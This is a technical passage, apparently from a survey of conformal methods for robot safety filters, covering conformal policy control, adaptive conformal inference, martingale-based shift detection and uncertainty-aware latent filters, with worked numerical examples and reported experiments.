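In a second simulation, one quadcopter flew among five others. The radius fell from 8 metres to about 1, and the quadcopter made more progress towards its goal than under the other rules. Every rule kept all the flights safe. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions among similarly cautious neighbours, so the change in policy hardly affected them. The allowance is therefore most useful when other agents react strongly.

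The proof's main assumption is also most doubtful when pedestrians react strongly. It says that a small change in the car's actions causes at most a proportionately small change in the pedestrian's next position. But a person waiting at a kerb may cross if the car slows a little more and stay put otherwise. A moderate sensitivity constant can't describe such a decision, and one large enough to cover it could push κ above 1.

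### Capping the change of policy

Instead of enlarging the margin to cover a new policy, a designer can limit how far the policy departs from the one that produced the data. Prinster and colleagues do this in a method called conformal policy control. It starts with a safe policy, whose failure probability is known to be at most α, and a new policy that someone has optimised for performance. Both choose actions at random with known probabilities. The method gives each action a probability proportional to

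min(new probability, c × safe probability),

where c is a cap on the likelihood ratio, the new probability divided by the safe one. If c is low enough, the result is the safe policy. If c is high enough, it is the new one.

Suppose a robot can approach each shelf slowly or fast. The safe policy chooses the fast approach 10 percent of the time and the new policy 80 percent. In 1,000 recorded decisions under the safe policy, 18 of 900 slow approaches and 20 of 100 fast ones ended in a near miss. The overall near-miss rate was 3.8 percent, but the new policy would raise it to about 16.4 percent. With α = 0.1, the designer wants to know how much of the new policy the robot can use.

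The method accounts for this by reweighting the recorded decisions, as for a covariate shift. If the capped policy chose the fast approach 42 percent of the time, each recorded fast approach would get a weight of 0.42/0.1 = 4.2 and each slow one 0.58/0.9, or about 0.64. The method also adds one imaginary failure with the largest possible weight, much as weighted conformal prediction treats the unseen deployment score as infinite. The weighted failure rate is then just under 10 percent. The corresponding cap is about 1.47, and any higher cap would push the rate over the limit.

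To use the capped policy, the robot draws an action from the new policy and accepts it with probability min(1, c × safe probability / new probability). If it rejects the action, it draws again. In the example, the robot accepts every slow approach but only 18 percent of the fast ones. The procedure is therefore a randomized safety filter that designers can apply without retraining the policy.

### Known probabilities and the bias of selection

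The weights in this example are exact because the robot's designers know how it chooses its actions. The probability of any recorded decision is the probability of the situation, times the probability of the action in that situation, times the probability of the outcome given both. If only the policy changes, the first and last factors stay the same and cancel in the ratio of new to old probabilities. The designers therefore don't need to know how common each camera image is or how likely a fast approach is to fail.

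Exact weights do not remove the bias that arises when someone uses the estimates to choose a policy. Suppose 20 candidate policies each fail 12 percent of the time, and engineers test each one in 100 independent runs. Each candidate has a 14 percent chance of failing at most 8 times, but there is a 95 percent chance that at least one of them will. Engineers who pick the candidate with the fewest failures will probably think they have met a 10 percent limit when they haven't. Decision theorists call this bias the optimizer's curse, and it occurs even when every individual estimate is unbiased.

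Conformal policy control includes the choice of cap in the calibration. It starts from the lowest cap and gradually raises it, stopping before the first value at which the weighted failure rate exceeds α, even if a more aggressive policy with a higher cap appears safe. Ordinary conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from coverage to other kinds of loss, requires the loss to fall steadily as the setting becomes more cautious. Prinster and colleagues replace that condition with a term for how much the chosen cap depends on any one recorded decision.

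Their theorem bounds the average failure probability by

α + max(α, 1 − α) × s,

where s is the average relative change in the cap when one decision in the calibration data is replaced by another. With α = 0.1 and s = 0.02, the bound is 11.8 percent. The guarantee is marginal, and a designer does not usually know s in advance. A cap that depends on a handful of rare failures could have a large s, so it would be wrong to read α as a strict limit.

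The weights are also harder to compute over several rounds, because each new policy depends on data from the previous ones. The exact formula then requires going through every possible order of the data, which soon becomes impossible. Prinster and colleagues instead treat all past policies as a single mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples. The theorem assumes exact weights, so it does not cover these approximations.

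### What the experiments with capped policies found

Only two of the three main experiments test policy control. The other tests the extended form of conformal risk control on medical answers written by a language model. The system removed claims whose confidence fell below a threshold, and the loss was the share of remaining claims that were false. This share can rise or fall as the threshold rises, so ordinary conformal risk control does not apply. The new method kept the average share at or below each target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

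The first test of policy control used active learning, in which a model selects its next training data. The researchers took three datasets, on robot arm movements, aerofoil noise and healthcare use, and marked some records as forbidden. The model tended to select the records with the most uncertain predictions, and these were often forbidden. With α = 0.2, the cap kept violations at the target while the model's predictions improved. In some cases the capped model predicted better than the uncapped one, perhaps because it wasted fewer selections.

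In the other test, a small language model designed sequences of 32 symbols in a task that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without a cap, the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80 percent. With the cap, it stayed under control and the designs still improved. Moderate caps, with α above 0.6, gave slightly better results than no cap at all. This is encouraging for laboratory work, where an infeasible design wastes a test, but a safety filter would need a far lower α.

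None of these tasks involves a moving vehicle, and the method is harder to use in control systems because most barrier filters compute a single action instead of choosing at random. If the old and new filters compute different actions, the likelihood ratio between them is zero or infinite, and the recorded runs can't be used to evaluate the new policy. In the one-dimensional example, the calibration policy always used −0.3 and the filter always began with at least 0.84, so reweighting could not have produced a valid margin. Designers would have to add some randomness to both policies before collecting data.

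The guarantee also requires the distribution of contexts, the situations in which the agent acts, to stay the same. A new floor plan would change it, and Prinster and colleagues advise recalibrating after such a change or accepting some loss of control over the risk. A moving robot's policy can also change this distribution, because a fast approach to one shelf affects where and how the robot approaches the next. The designer can avoid this by treating a whole run as one decision, with the starting state as its context. The likelihood ratio of the run is then the product of the ratios at each step. If the new policy is 5 percent more likely than the old one to take each of 100 actions, the ratio for the run is about 130, so a few recorded runs may receive almost all the weight.

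## Margins that adjust during deployment

The episodic method in the previous section holds the margin fixed during each batch of runs. A filter can also adjust its margin after every decision, becoming more cautious after an error and less cautious after a success. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) gives a rule of this kind whose guarantee holds for any sequence of data, however large the shift and even if the filter itself causes it. But the guarantee covers only the average error rate over a long deployment.

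### The update rule

An error here is a step whose score exceeds the margin. Adaptive conformal inference keeps a running value αₜ, which usually starts at the target error rate α. At each step t it does the following:

1. Set the margin to the (1 − αₜ)-quantile of the recorded scores. If αₜ is below 0, the margin is infinite. If αₜ is above 1, the margin is so low that every score exceeds it.
2. Act, observe the score, and set errₜ to 1 if the score exceeds the margin and to 0 otherwise.
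3. Compute αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ), where λ is a fixed step size.

An error therefore lowers αₜ by λ(1 − α), and a success raises it by λα.

Suppose the warehouse robot ends every trip with a test stop, and its engineers choose α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05. They keep the original 99 scores and use the conformal rank rule, so the first margin is 90 centimetres. If the first test stop overruns the margin, αₜ falls to 0.055 and the margin rises to 95 centimetres. A second overrun lowers αₜ to 0.01 and raises the margin to 99 centimetres. A third lowers αₜ to −0.035, which makes the margin infinite, so the filter cancels the next trip. No stop can overrun an infinite margin, so a cancelled trip counts as a success and raises αₜ by 0.005. After nine cancelled trips, αₜ is back at 0.01, and the robot drives again with a margin of 99 centimetres.

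The proof only adds up the updates. After T steps,

αₜ₌T₊₁ = α₁ + λ(αT − number of errors),

so the error rate differs from α by exactly (α₁ − αₜ₌T₊₁)/(λT). The value αₜ cannot fall below −λ, because errors stop once it is negative, and it cannot rise above 1 + λ, because beyond 1 every step is an error. Therefore

|error rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + λ) / (λT).

This argument needs no assumption about the data because it doesn't use a probability distribution. It does need a setting at which errors are impossible. An infinite margin formally satisfies this requirement, but for a filter it means giving control to the backup policy. In the proof, this counts as a success regardless of what happens afterward.

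With λ = 0.05 and target and initial rates of 0.2, the bound allows the error rate to differ from the target by up to 0.17 after 100 steps and 0.017 after 1,000. Most of this allowance is for error rates below the target. The number of errors can exceed the target number by at most (α₁ + λ)/λ = 5, so the error rate is at most 25 percent after 100 steps and 20.5 percent after 1,000.

A larger λ tightens the bound and makes the margin react faster to a shift, but also makes it swing more. Gibbs and Candès used λ = 0.005 to predict the daily volatility of share prices with 90 percent coverage. At that step size, the bound allows a deviation of 36 percentage points after 500 days, but measured coverage over 500-day windows stayed about as close to 90 percent as it would with independent errors. With a fixed quantile, coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae dropped badly during the 2008 financial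 crisis. The good results depended on a score that divided each prediction error by the predicted volatility. Without that division, coverage swung widely even with the adaptive rule.

The best λ depends on how fast conditions change, which a designer seldom knows. Gibbs and Candès's follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), bounds the coverage over short periods even when the size of the shift is unknown, provided that coverage changes smoothly with αₜ.

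### What a long-run average permits

Errors can cluster. Suppose λ = 0.05 and the target error rate and initial αₜ are both 0.2. After 80 steps without an error, αₜ reaches 1. If the robot's brakes then overheat and every score exceeds all earlier ones, the next 25 steps can all be errors before αₜ returns to zero. The error rate over the 105 steps is 24 percent, which is within the bound.

The long quiet period made this cluster possible, because the rule relaxes the margin until errors occur. A designer can prevent this by never letting αₜ rise above its starting value. The cap can only lower αₜ, so the upper limit on the number of errors still holds, and the longest possible run of errors in this example falls from 25 to 5. The filter may make fewer errors than its target allows, which somewhat reduces performance without reducing safety.

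Adaptive conformal inference keeps moving the margin even when conditions never change. Suppose the runs are independent and a designer sets the margin to the exact 0.9-quantile of the scores. The number of errors in 10,000 steps then has a standard deviation of 30. With λ = 0.05 and α₁ = 0.1, adaptive conformal inference never lets the number of errors exceed its target by more than 3 or fall short by more than 19. It can keep the count this close only by repeatedly making the margin too large or too small.

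Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that no other rule avoids this. A method can keep the error rate within order 1/√T of the target on every data sequence and still perform as well on independent data as ordinary conformal prediction, up to a constant factor. Guaranteeing a gap that shrinks faster than 1/√T forces extra swings in coverage, but only if the guarantee is that tight against both too many errors and too few. A safety filter needs only the limit on too many errors, so its designer has no reason to accept the swings.

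The rule can also meet its target without ever choosing a suitable margin. Suppose worn brakes make every overrun longer than 99 centimetres, and the engineers still use the original 99 scores. Every finite margin taken from those scores is then too small. The robot makes one trip with too small a margin, cancels the next nine, and repeats this cycle, so its error rate is exactly 10 percent. Adding the new overruns to the list would let the margin grow to a useful size, but the theorem does not require this.

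Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, rule out such behaviour by also limiting regret, which is the total loss minus the loss of the best fixed margin in hindsight. The loss at each step grows with the distance between margin and score, with a heavier penalty when the margin is too small. A method that alternates between infinite and useless margins has high regret even on simple data. Their algorithm keeps regret low within every shorter interval as well as over the whole deployment, so good results in the first month cannot offset poor results in the second. A designer still has to check both regret and coverage, since *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) finds that low regret does not ensure coverage when the data can be arbitrary.

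None of these refinements helps when a single error is fatal. A target error rate of 1 percent over 1,000 steps allows about ten errors, and if one of them destroys the robot, the margin cannot be updated again. Long-run averages suit errors that the system can recover from, such as a brief loss of clearance. Designers of a filter against crashes need a further argument that it will detect smaller errors before a crash occurs.

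### Controlling the average loss directly

An error in a prediction may have no effect on safety. If a robot mispredicts a pedestrian on the far side of a square, adaptive conformal inference enlarges its regions around everyone. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, instead update a setting of the decision rule according to the loss each decision causes. If that setting is a margin r, their rule is

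rₜ₊₁ = rₜ + λ(ℓₜ − ℓ*),

where ℓₜ is the observed loss, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and ℓ* is the target. A loss above the target raises the margin in proportion.

The theorem requires a margin r_safe with the following property: if the margin stays at or above r_safe for K steps in a row, the average loss over those steps is at most ℓ*, whatever happens in the environment. The K steps allow for inertia, since even the most cautious planner cannot turn a moving vehicle at once. If the initial margin r₁ is at most r_safe + λ, the average loss after T steps, for T of at least K, is at most

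ℓ* + ((r_safe − r₁)/λ + K)/T.

The proof again sums the updates, but it now requires that r_safe exist in the physical world. Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that showing that it does takes knowledge of the particular system. In *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024), Huriot and Sibai combine the same theory with control barrier functions for robots that must avoid other agents.

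Lekeufack and colleagues tested their rule on a simulated robot that crossed a crowded junction among pedestrians from a video recording. The robot reached its goal in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision at three of the four step sizes, but took 20 seconds and collided at the smallest. A planner using adaptive conformal inference took 25 to 27 seconds and collided at every step size tested. Sometimes its prediction regions grew too slowly for the robot to swerve. At other times they grew so large that the robot had to stand still and pedestrians walked into it, so an infinite margin was not a safe setting here.

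The target in this test was an average distance of at least two metres to the nearest person. The run that used the smallest step size and collided averaged 3.3 metres. A planner that ignored people averaged 4.1 metres and also collided. Both met the target, so the guarantee cannot explain why the other runs were safe. A loss equal to 1 during a collision and 0 otherwise would match the danger better, but it would also be 0 for near misses, so the rule could not use them to adjust the margin.

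A limit on the average failure rate suits another of their experiments, in which a robot picked items from a conveyor belt, because a dropped item does little harm and the next one arrives moments later. The rule adjusted the belt's speed to keep failed grasps at or below 5 percent. Over 1,000 simulated runs, it kept the average failure rate within that limit and performed as well as a method that knew the best speed in advance.

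### ACoFi: an adaptive threshold for a switching filter

Adaptive Conformal Filtering (ACoFi), by Huriot and colleagues, applies adaptive conformal inference to the switching filter with a learned safety value. After each step, the filter observes the new state and uses its neural network to re-estimate the action's safety value. The score is the amount by which the first estimate exceeded the updated one, or zero if it did not. The margin is a quantile of past scores, adjusted by the rule above. The nominal action passes only if its estimated value exceeds the margin plus a small threshold. When αₜ falls too low, the margin becomes infinite and the backup policy takes over.

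In the first test, a simulated car used overhead images to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles. At every step, random disturbances changed its speed to between zero and twice the normal value, its steering by up to a full steering command, or both. The table gives per-run averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps each, with α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. A violation is a step where the learned safety value is at or below the threshold.

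| Disturbance | Violations, no filter | Violations, fixed threshold | Violations, ACoFi | Backup steps, fixed | Backup steps, ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

ACoFi had fewer violations in every condition, and every car reached all five goals. The long-run guarantee explains little of these results, because it permits violations in 20 percent of steps and even the unfiltered car violated the threshold in only about 3 percent.

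The second test, CarGoal, was harder. A car with two driven wheels had to reach as many goals as possible in 1,000 steps among fixed and movable obstacles. The results are averages over 25 runs.

| Policy | Violations | Backup steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.5 | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.4 | 44.0 | 415.8 | 1.32 |
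| ACoFi, α = 0.2 | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

At α = 0.1, ACoFi reduced violations by 86 percent compared with the fixed threshold and used the backup policy only slightly more often. The car reached 0.80 goals with ACoFi and 1.16 with the fixed threshold, both far below the nearly six it reached without a filter.

The theorem limits errors as a share of all steps. Huriot and colleagues also state the limit for the steps taken by the nominal policy alone, but this does not follow from the theorem. At α = 0.1, the nominal policy acted in about 54 percent of the CarGoal steps. If all the permitted errors fell there, the error rate in those steps would be about 19 percent.

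A more serious limitation is that the guarantee and the violation count both use the learned safety value, and the tables do not report how often the car hit an obstacle. If the network rates a dangerous state as safe, neither the filter nor the evaluation detects the danger. Huriot and colleagues call their result a soft guarantee and assume that errors in the learned value tend to accompany changes in real safety.

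Cao and Bansal (2026) show in *When World Models Lie* how that assumption can fail. They trained the networks on a simulated car with normal grip and then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. In the drive they illustrate, ACoFi and the other existing filters let the car collide. The learned value of every position in the zone was still based on normal speed, so it was too high. Because the values before and after a step could roughly agree even when both were wrong, the score stayed low.

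Cao and Bansal instead score the distance between the state the model predicted and the state it infers from the next camera image. Adaptive conformal inference turns these scores into a radius, and the filter uses the lowest learned safety value within that radius of the predicted state. When the car entered the slippery zone, the prediction errors rose and the filter steered away in time. To prevent excessive caution, Cao and Bansal cap the radius at a value calibrated on earlier trajectories. With the cap, their coverage theorem requires the new trajectory to be exchangeable with the earlier ones, which is the assumption the adaptive rule was meant to avoid. A slippery zone that was absent from the calibration data violates this assumption.

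### Weighing errors by their cost

The update in adaptive conformal inference is the same after a near miss as after a severe violation. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, replace errₜ in the update with

errₜ × (1 + w·cₜ).

Here cₜ is the cost of any safety violation at step t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the designer chooses the weight w. An error without a violation has cₜ = 0 and counts the same as before.

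With α = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and w = 100, a harmless error lowers αₜ by 0.009, while an error that leads to a violation with cost 0.5 lowers it by 0.509. The second error would take αₜ from 0.1 to about −0.41. Each success adds only 0.001, so the margin would then stay at its maximum for about 400 steps.

The weighted errors average α in the long run, which limits both the frequency of violations and the average cost. The controller acts only if the predicted safety value is at least the margin, so a violation can occur only when the prediction was wrong by more than the margin. Every violation is therefore an error, so the frequency of violations is at most α. The average cost is at most α/w, which is 0.001 in this example.

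The proof requires that some permitted action always exists, even at the maximum margin, which is the largest possible prediction error. Wu and colleagues suggest emergency braking or hovering as this action. The method avoids assumptions about how errors are distributed but still relies on a fallback that works in the worst case.

They tested the method on four simulated systems whose tasks conflicted with safety. In MountainCar, a car in a valley had to move as fast as possible without leaving a permitted range of speeds and positions. The table shows results from 10,000-step simulations with w = 100. Lower values are better in every column, including the negative task costs.

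| Method | α | Steps with a violation | Average violation cost | Task cost (× 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1 | 5.98% | 0.00376 | −2.06 |
| Cost-aware | 0.1 | 1.53% | 0.00079 | −1.91 |
| Standard | 0.01 | 0.89% | 0.00023 | −1.94 |
| Cost-aware | 0.01 | 0.30% | 0.00007 | −1.88 |

At equal α, the cost-aware rule was much safer and slightly worse at the task. But the standard rule with α = 0.01 beat the cost-aware rule with α = 0.1 in all three columns, so lowering α could have given a similar benefit on this system. Quick recovery is the stronger argument for weighting. In a plotted stretch of another simulation, the cost-aware controller returned to the permitted region after one violation, while the standard one had ten violations.

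### Outcomes the filter never sees

All these rules require prompt feedback on whether the last decision was an error. Gibbs and Candès note that their method applies only when each outcome becomes known before the next step. If outcomes arrive 20 steps late, up to 20 further errors can occur before the margin adjusts for the first.

A filter's data also has gaps that waiting will not fill. When the filter vetoes an action, nobody observes what that action would have done, so the data cannot show that the veto was unnecessary. Cancelled trips, which test nothing, still count as successes.

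ACoFi always computes the score for the action that the system carried out. While the backup policy is in control, the scores measure how well the network predicts the backup policy's actions, and the filter then applies the resulting margin to the nominal policy. If the network predicts slow, cautious driving more accurately than fast driving, a long period under the backup policy relaxes the margin just before the nominal policy returns.

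Statisticians have studied milder forms of missing feedback. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, consider a system that learns the right answer only if its prediction set contains it, such as a search tool whose user can confirm a document only from the list shown. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) extends the problem to arbitrary data. In both cases, a system that doesn't learn the right answer still learns that its prediction was wrong, whereas a safety filter that issues a veto doesn't learn whether the veto was correct.

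*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies predictions that never receive feedback. Its method occasionally asks for the right answer instead of predicting. It chooses these occasions at random, so the answers are representative of all the cases. Over T decisions, it asks in a fraction T^(−1/3) of them, which is 10 percent for 1,000 decisions and 1 percent for a million. Its expected coverage falls short of the target by an amount that is also of order T^(−1/3).

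A system that monitors text can ask by sending the case to a human reviewer. A robot would have to carry out randomly chosen actions that the filter would have vetoed. Engineers could do this in a simulator or a closed test area, but hardly in a warehouse full of people. The theorem also assumes that the sequence of cases is fixed in advance, but each action a moving robot takes affects the situations it meets next.

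## Detecting that a calibration no longer applies

The allowances η and ρ cover only shifts that the engineers anticipated. To detect other shifts, engineers can monitor the scores during deployment and raise an alarm when new scores no longer resemble the recorded ones. They can limit how often false alarms occur, but they cannot guarantee that an alarm will come before an accident.

### A running bet against exchangeability

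The monitor converts each new score into a conformal p-value, which is its rank among the scores so far, expressed as a fraction. If no two scores are equal,

p = (number of earlier scores above the new one + U) / (n + 1),

where U is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. If the warehouse robot overruns by 95.5 centimetres after its 99 recorded stops, four earlier overruns are longer, so p lies between 0.04 and 0.05. If the scores are exchangeable, then by the rank argument p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If each new score then joins the list, successive p-values are also independent, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show.

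One small p-value is weak evidence of a shift, because a tenth of all p-values fall below 0.1 even without one. A conformal test martingale combines the evidence from many p-values into the wealth of an imaginary gambler. *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (2012) describes this gambler as starting with a capital of 1 and never risking bankruptcy. Before each stop, the gambler chooses a function h that is nonnegative and averages 1 between 0 and 1. After the stop, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by h(p), where p is that stop's p-value. To bet on long overruns, the gambler chooses a function that is large for small p, such as 1.5 − p or the bolder 1/(2√p).

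Under exchangeability every bet is fair, since the average factor is 1. Let β be the false-alarm probability that the engineers accept, and suppose the gambler stops when the wealth first reaches 1/β, or after T bets if it never does. The average final wealth is still 1. Wealth is never negative, and it is at least 1/β in every game that reached the threshold, so

1 ≥ (1/β) × P(wealth reaches 1/β within T bets).

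This probability is therefore at most β. The bound, known as Ville's inequality, holds for the whole deployment because T can be as large as we like.

The table shows two ordinary stops by the robot, then three more after the owner polishes the floor. U is always 0.5 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Overrun | p | Wealth with 1.5 − p | Wealth with 1/(2√p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.5 cm | 0.695 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
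| 80.5 cm | 0.193 | 1.05 | 0.68 |
| 104 cm, polished | 0.005 | 1.57 | 4.87 |
| 92.5 cm, polished | 0.083 | 2.23 | 8.48 |
| 115 cm, polished | 0.005 | 3.33 | 61.2 |

With β = 0.05, the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 20. The bolder bet reaches that level on the third stop after the polish. The cautious bet can multiply the wealth by at most 1.5 per stop, so it needs at least five more stops. All three stops after the polish exceeded the 90-centimetre margin, so even the faster alarm came after three errors.

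The gambler may use past p-values, but not the raw scores, to choose the next bet. *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains that if the wealth process had to stay fair to someone who sees all the data, it could never change and so could not detect anything.

If the engineers keep adding new scores to the list, it fills with shifted scores after a shift, and later ones begin to look ordinary. They could compare new stops with the original 99 alone, but if those 99 happened to be unusually short, the wealth would grow without any shift. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) describes a correction that subtracts an amount from the return on every bet. With 99 runs and a 5 percent allowance for an unlucky calibration set, the simplest version of this correction lets wealth grow steadily only if the average p-value differs from one half by more than 0.14. If the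 engineers accept another 5 percent for false alarms, the total false-alarm probability is at most 9.75 percent.

### Why a quiet monitor does not prove safety

A gambler who bets while nothing is wrong usually loses. With the bolder bet, the median wealth after 100 ordinary stops is a few billionths, and the gambler must win back the losses before an alarm can sound. In *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove that the detection delay can therefore grow in proportion to the time before the shift. In one of their examples, a shift after 10,000 observations would almost certainly go undetected for at least 900 more.

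They remedy this by dividing the initial wealth among many gamblers who start at different times. A gambler who starts just after the shift has lost nothing. The detection delay then grows only with the logarithm of the time before the shift. Liu and colleagues prove that no method with the same kind of false-alarm guarantee can avoid this logarithmic growth, even if it is given the distributions before and after the shift. In their tests, a version of the remedy detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier conformal monitors when the shift came after 4,000 to 8,000 ordinary observations.

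Small shifts take a long time to detect in any case. Suppose a fault doubles the robot's failure rate from 1 to 2 percent. A gambler who knows both rates and starts betting at the moment of the fault increases the logarithm of wealth by an average of 0.0039 per stop. Reaching a wealth of 20 takes about 765 stops, of which about 15 fail. A rare hazard can cause harm before there is any evidence of it. If one stop in 200 now hits a patch of oil, the first evidence is a long slide, which may itself be the accident.

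The monitor also cannot detect changes that do not affect the score. The misplaced shelf from an earlier example does not change any overrun, so it cannot trigger an alarm based on overruns.

Adaptation can also hide a shift. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied forecasting models that correct themselves during use. The corrected model adapted to a lasting change within one forecast period, and its errors then showed little sign of the change, while the errors of the original, frozen model stayed high. Designers of a self-updating filter should therefore keep monitoring a frozen copy of its model.

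The same study shows that overlapping forecasts can cause false alarms. On five public data streams, including weather and electricity use, the wealth crossed its threshold in all 180 runs, when no more than about nine would be expected if the data were exchangeable. Each forecast covered 96 time steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 outcomes and their errors were strongly dependent. In a simulation without any change, this overlap alone raised the number of false alarms from 2 or 3 in 60 runs to 58 or 59. A monitor that treats every time step of a robot's run as a new observation risks the same problem, which is another reason to use one score per run.

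### Which shifts call for recalibration

An ordinary conformal martingale reacts to any detectable departure from exchangeability, including harmless ones. If the robot starts making more of its stops at low speed, its overruns become shorter, and a martingale that also grows when large p-values become too frequent will raise an alarm even though the margin is still safe.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reduces such alarms by running two monitors, one that tracks only the inputs, such as speed and floor type, and one that tracks the scores. When the input monitor detects a change, the score monitor starts weighting the recorded runs by estimated likelihood ratios, as for a covariate shift. If the weights are right and outcomes in each situation have not changed, the weighted p-values are again uniform and the wealth does not tend to grow. The combination of alarms suggests what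 has changed.

| Input monitor | Score monitor | Diagnosis | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Quiet | Covariate shift that weights can absorb | More stops on wet floors |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too severe for weights | A floor type absent from the records |
| Quiet | Alarm | Concept shift | Worn brakes |

The diagnosis can be wrong. If the robot moves to a wetter building just as its brakes wear out, both monitors may sound, and engineers following the rule would attribute the alarms to the floors. Either way, they need new runs after a score alarm.

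In a test on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues introduced a mild covariate shift after 500 observations. Coverage stayed above its 90 percent target, but the ordinary martingale raised an alarm, while the weighted one did not. On photographs with altered brightness, the weighted martingale raised an alarm under the most severe change but not under mild or moderate ones.

In tests on three datasets with a false-alarm probability of 1 percent, the weighted monitor took an average of 116 to 190 observations to detect a concept shift, about as long as the ordinary martingale. A method that tracked coverage errors directly took 537 to 803. For engineers who can tolerate an occasional false alarm, a version that guarantees only a long average time between false alarms took 102 to 156. Even that delay would leave a robot driving for a long time with a margin that is too small.

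The theory requires that each new observation depend on the values of earlier ones but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues added this condition in a correction after finding a counterexample to their original theorem. Independent runs satisfy it, but successive states of a moving robot do not. Adapting the margin after every error can also violate it, because the margin, and therefore the robot's behaviour, then depends on the order of past errors.

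### Treating unfamiliar states as failures

A monitor that detects errors only after they occur cannot prevent the first one. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a switching filter designed to keep the robot out of situations in which its model is unreliable. The filter uses a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers (the latent state) and predicts how that state will change under each action. Such a model can wrongly predict a harmless outcome for an action that was not in its training data. In one example, a simulated car drives into an obstacle that was missing from the training data, and the model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place.

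The method measures unfamiliarity by disagreement. Several networks learn to predict the next latent state from the same data, and each also estimates how random that state is. Subtracting the average randomness of the individual predictions from the randomness of all the predictions combined leaves the part due to lack of knowledge. A conformal threshold then determines how much disagreement counts as unfamiliar:

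1. For each of N calibration runs, compute the disagreement at every step and take a high quantile of these values as the run's score.
2. Set the threshold to the conformal rank of the N scores.
3. Treat every imagined step above the threshold as a failure when computing the safety value and training the backup policy.

Because of step 3, the backup policy learns to avoid unfamiliar states as well as known dangers.

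The conformal guarantee limits the share of familiar runs in which the filter wrongly flags more than a chosen fraction of steps, but it does not limit how many dangerous states the filter misses. Other robot monitors have the same limitation. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates its alarm on successful runs, which bounds false alarms but not missed failures, and notes that the false-alarm bound is only approximate for new tasks.

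Seo and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car whose training data contained no failures. With the calibrated threshold, the filter correctly classified 93 percent of safe states and 95 percent of unsafe ones. With a threshold 0.3 higher, it recognised only 43 percent of the unsafe states.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table gives results from 1,000 starting positions.

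| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| UNISafe, noise included in uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

With UNISafe, one attempt in five failed, half the rate of the unfiltered policy. The version that did not separate random noise from lack of knowledge failed slightly less often but left more than a quarter of attempts unfinished. The researchers also replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower when a real robot arm played Jenga. UNISafe prevented more collapses than a filter that accounted for only the recorded kinds of failure.

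The main objection is that unfamiliar states are often harmless. In the block task, UNISafe replaced five times as many actions as the filter for known failures. Cao and Bansal found a stronger effect when a simulated arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They disturbed the world model by changing its time step or delaying its camera images. UNISafe then had the fewest failures of the filters tested, but it flagged so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled.

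Familiar-looking states can also be dangerous. When Cao and Bansal sent a simulated car into the slippery zone described in the previous section, the networks' disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. The scores were almost the same inside and outside the zone. All the networks had learned from drives with normal grip, so they could agree on the same wrong prediction. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be wrong even in familiar states, and they claim a statistical guarantee only for detecting unfamiliar steps, not for the filter as a whole.

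Some of the caution comes from compressing the images. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that if a safe and an unsafe state share one latent state, the filter must treat them alike, so a filter that rarely accepts a failure will refuse the safe state too. Of the three designs the paper compared, the one with a separate network for encoding safety refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

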